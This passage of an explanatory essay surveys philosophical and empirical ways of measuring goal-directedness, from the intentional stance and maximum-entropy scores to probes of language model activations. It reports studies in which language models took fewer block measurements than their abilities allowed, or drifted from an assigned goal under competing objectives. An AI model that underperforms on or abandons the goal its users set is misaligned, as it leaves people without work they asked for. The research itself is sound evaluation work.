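In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the observer attributes to a system a goal and an environment that the system "believes" it is in. This environment need not resemble the real one. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would be the best way to reach the goal in that environment.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. We can say that a stone lying in the grass believes it will lose all hope of success if it moves, which makes lying still its only rational option. We can do the same for anything whose behaviour is not random. Random behaviour can't be the only rational option, because if tossing a coin were the best policy, always choosing heads would be just as good. But we can still give a system that behaves randomly a goal that it will reach whatever it does.

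So being able to describe a system as rational is no evidence that it has a goal. McGregor and colleagues point out that this challenges tests like the one using agents and devices. The best response is that some attributions are much better than others. The belief we gave the stone just restates what the stone does, so it is no shorter than an ordinary description and predicts no better. McGregor and colleagues agree that such attributions are rarely useful, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to rank them.

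They also found that the beliefs we attribute can depend on the goal. Suppose a spy has to get a message out at least once. Her first attempt had a 90 per cent chance of working, but she can't find out whether it did. A second attempt will matter only if the first one failed, so she should plan it as if it had. Someone who started watching at that point could describe her as believing that the first attempt failed, even though she thinks it probably succeeded.

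### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a given goal predicts a system's behaviour. They represent the goal by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. The score is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where d is what the system does in situation s, n is the number of options it has there, and Σ adds up all its decisions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The probability p(d | s) comes from a model of something that pursues the goal, and "max" means that we use whichever of these models predicts best.

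Each level of success that a pursuer could have corresponds to one model, which is as random as possible while still achieving that level. The model therefore includes no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The name comes from *entropy*, a measure of randomness. For a single decision, the model gives each option a probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. All options are equally likely when β is 0, and the best option is almost certain to be chosen when β is very large.

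Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and that it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1, the best model has a β of about 0.69 and also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. The creature that turns towards the lamp nine times in ten scores 0.368 per trial, or 3.68 over ten trials, which is roughly the natural logarithm of 40, the ratio calculated earlier. The score therefore measures how much evidence there is that the behaviour is not random.

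The score doesn't change if we rescale the utilities, and it is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. It also doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

They tested the score on a simulated agent that had to reach a target at the edge of a grid without going over a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the best possible behaviour fell. A larger target is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of careful aim. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, instead of using the goal the agent had been given, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than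 the given one.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Any system that isn't random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so we have to look at outcomes beyond its own actions. If we then leave out the outcome it is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a goal may predict behaviour only in familiar surroundings, just as "turn left" predicted it only until we moved the lamp.

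### Goals and mistakes

A creature that tries to avoid the lamp but turns the wrong way 90 per cent of the time behaves exactly like one that seeks the lamp and slips 10 per cent of the time. Moving the lamp won't help, because the two will still behave alike. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. Their argument goes roughly like this:

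1. Behaviour results from a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the system's biases and mistakes.
2. Suppose an observer knows exactly what the system would do in every situation.
3. For any goal, there is a possible planner that would turn it into that behaviour. For example, the planner might ignore the goal and always produce the same behaviour.
4. So behaviour alone does not rule out any goal.

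This is worse than Scheffler's problem, in which a waiting cat could have any of several goals. Further experiments could rule out some of the cat's possible goals, but here the observer already knows the result of every experiment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of goal and planner doesn't rule out absurd ones, because some of those are among the simplest. They measure a combination's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. One absurd combination has no goal and a planner that produces the behaviour directly. Another has the goal of doing exactly what the system does and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Neither takes much longer to describe than the behaviour itself, and no combination that produces the behaviour can have a description much shorter than that.

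Every sensible combination of goal and planner also has a counterpart of about the same length, with both reversed. If the sensible combination describes a chess player who wants to win and plays fairly well, the reversed one describes a player who wants to lose but always picks the move that a player who wanted to win would pick. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language that favours the sensible combination, but only by building the right answer into it.

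We can predict the chess player's moves without knowing which twin she is, but we need to know in order to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. If such a machine chose the wrong twin, it would help her lose.

### Assumptions that help

The result means that we have to assume something about how systems pursue goals before we can identify them. Dennett's stance already includes the assumption that the system is rational. Even the weaker assumption that a system does better than chance at reaching its goal rules out the lamp-avoider that is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

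Many methods for inferring goals also assume that mistakes are random and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This works for occasional slips but not for systematic failings. If someone has been trying for years to give up smoking but buys cigarettes every morning, these methods would infer that the person wants to smoke.

Another option is to measure the planner separately. If we know how well someone plays chess when she clearly wants to win, we can tell whether she is trying in today's game. This assumes that her ability has stayed the same and that we were right about what she wanted before. Devaluation tests similarly assume that a rat wants a food less after the food has made it ill.

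Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list assumptions under which behaviour can in principle identify a goal. The system must know everything relevant about its surroundings, always act optimally, and continue to do so in new environments, which the experimenter must be able to design. These conditions are very demanding, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that language model agents meet them.

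Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative" and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. We can't deduce these assumptions from behaviour, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. For example, it would be unreasonable to conclude that everyone who loses at chess wanted to lose.

### Unable or not trying?

Researchers have applied these ideas to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. When a model does a task badly, it may lack the ability or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring the abilities first. They define goal-directedness as

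(actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's abilities would allow 18. If it builds a tower of 17 centimetres, its score is 2/3. A less able model that reaches 17 centimetres scores 1 if that is the most its abilities allow.

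The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, the error is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2 centimetres. Building the tallest tower was one of four main tasks. The others were to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible, to build those towers despite distractions and disrupted moves, and to do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

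Everitt and colleagues also set the parts of these tasks separately, such as estimating the height of one block, to find out what each model could do. They tested eight models 30 times on each task and used the results to simulate how well each model would do if it fully used its abilities.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Neither of these two completed the building task perfectly, but both did about as well as their abilities allowed, which is what the score measures rather than success.

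When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved, but it still did worse than its abilities allowed. The length of the larger tasks did not explain the decline in measuring either. But a model might measure less because it is pursuing another goal. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the instructions.

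The problem of separating goals from mistakes also recurs here, because the method assumes that the models use their full ability on the separate parts. A model that underperformed on those as well would seem less able than it was, and so more goal-directed. The assumption is reasonable if the parts are short and easy.

All eight models are now well behind the best ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. A later study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), tested another aspect of goal-directedness, persistence, by giving models a goal and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but every model tested drifted to some degree.

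Arghal and colleagues asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way across grids to a target square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to how well it did, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a habit like "turn left". When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the target. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the target in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who assumes that the model is trying to reach the target can therefore predict most of what it did, and can predict more by also assuming that it is drawn to keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

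### Reading goals from a network

A mistaken move might also come from a mistaken belief. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to work out what was in each square of the grid from the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The probe was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time, and its rough map usually put the model and the target close to their real positions.

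On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on this map. The model may therefore have been acting sensibly on a false belief, like the woman who walks to a shut shop. But the evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. Some mistakes would match the map by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, against 82.5 per cent for the map. Changing the activations at a single layer, in the places where the probe had read them, did not change the model's moves, so we don't know that the map guided those moves.

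An earlier project, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), tried to detect goal-directedness itself in activations. It started from a ratio like the one in the light example, comparing how likely a behaviour is if we pick a goal at random and pursue it well with how likely it is if we pick a behaviour at random. It also compared goals that give rewards in only a few situations with goals that give rewards in many, since rare rewards seem to require more planning.

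The second comparison was applied to versions of the language model Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics problems, some with feedback on one randomly chosen token in each text and others with feedback on every token. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their activations. It also correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems with feedback on one token, ten tokens or all of them. This shows that the kind of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the trace is a goal, because feedback on one random token doesn't obviously give a model more of a goal than feedback on every token.

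Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tried a related method in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it. However, anyone could have identified a network's task by giving it a few examples and looking at its answers. The experiment is evidence against reading goals directly from weights, but it gives no reason to doubt behavioural tests.

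### Can any measure be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, partly because we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or any food. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. To measure goal-directedness, we first have to choose one of these descriptions.

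They also describe cases where the measures fail. If a maze contains no cheese, searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole looks the same as one that doesn't care. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, so the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

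Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure shows only how well a system fits the model used to describe it. They think Dennett's followers should accept this, because his view allows several equally good interpretations of a system.

This is partly right, but a relation can be objective. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to another car, but once we choose, the speed isn't a matter of opinion. Likewise, once we specify the mouse's options and the outcomes that interest us, everyone who does the calculation correctly will get 0.19. It is harder to say whether anything makes one choice of outcomes better than another.

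We can often answer that with tests like those for the waiting cat and the lever-pressing rats, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or moving the mouse from the maze with no cheese to one that has some. The competing mice show that a goal can be hard to measure, but Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that this does not mean it is absent.

A different answer is to look for something that explains why a goal predicts behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes experiments to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. If such experiments work, they will give us a reason other than convenience to prefer one description. But we would still need to explain why the stored information is about one outcome rather than another, which was the difficulty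 with the thermostat's dial.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings. They would prefer to put artificial agents in realistic simulations and study features such as persistence, without trying to define or detect particular goals. This may be a good way to find out whether a system is dangerous, but the observer still has to choose a description, because a system can only be persistent with respect to some outcome and the observer must decide which outcome to look for.
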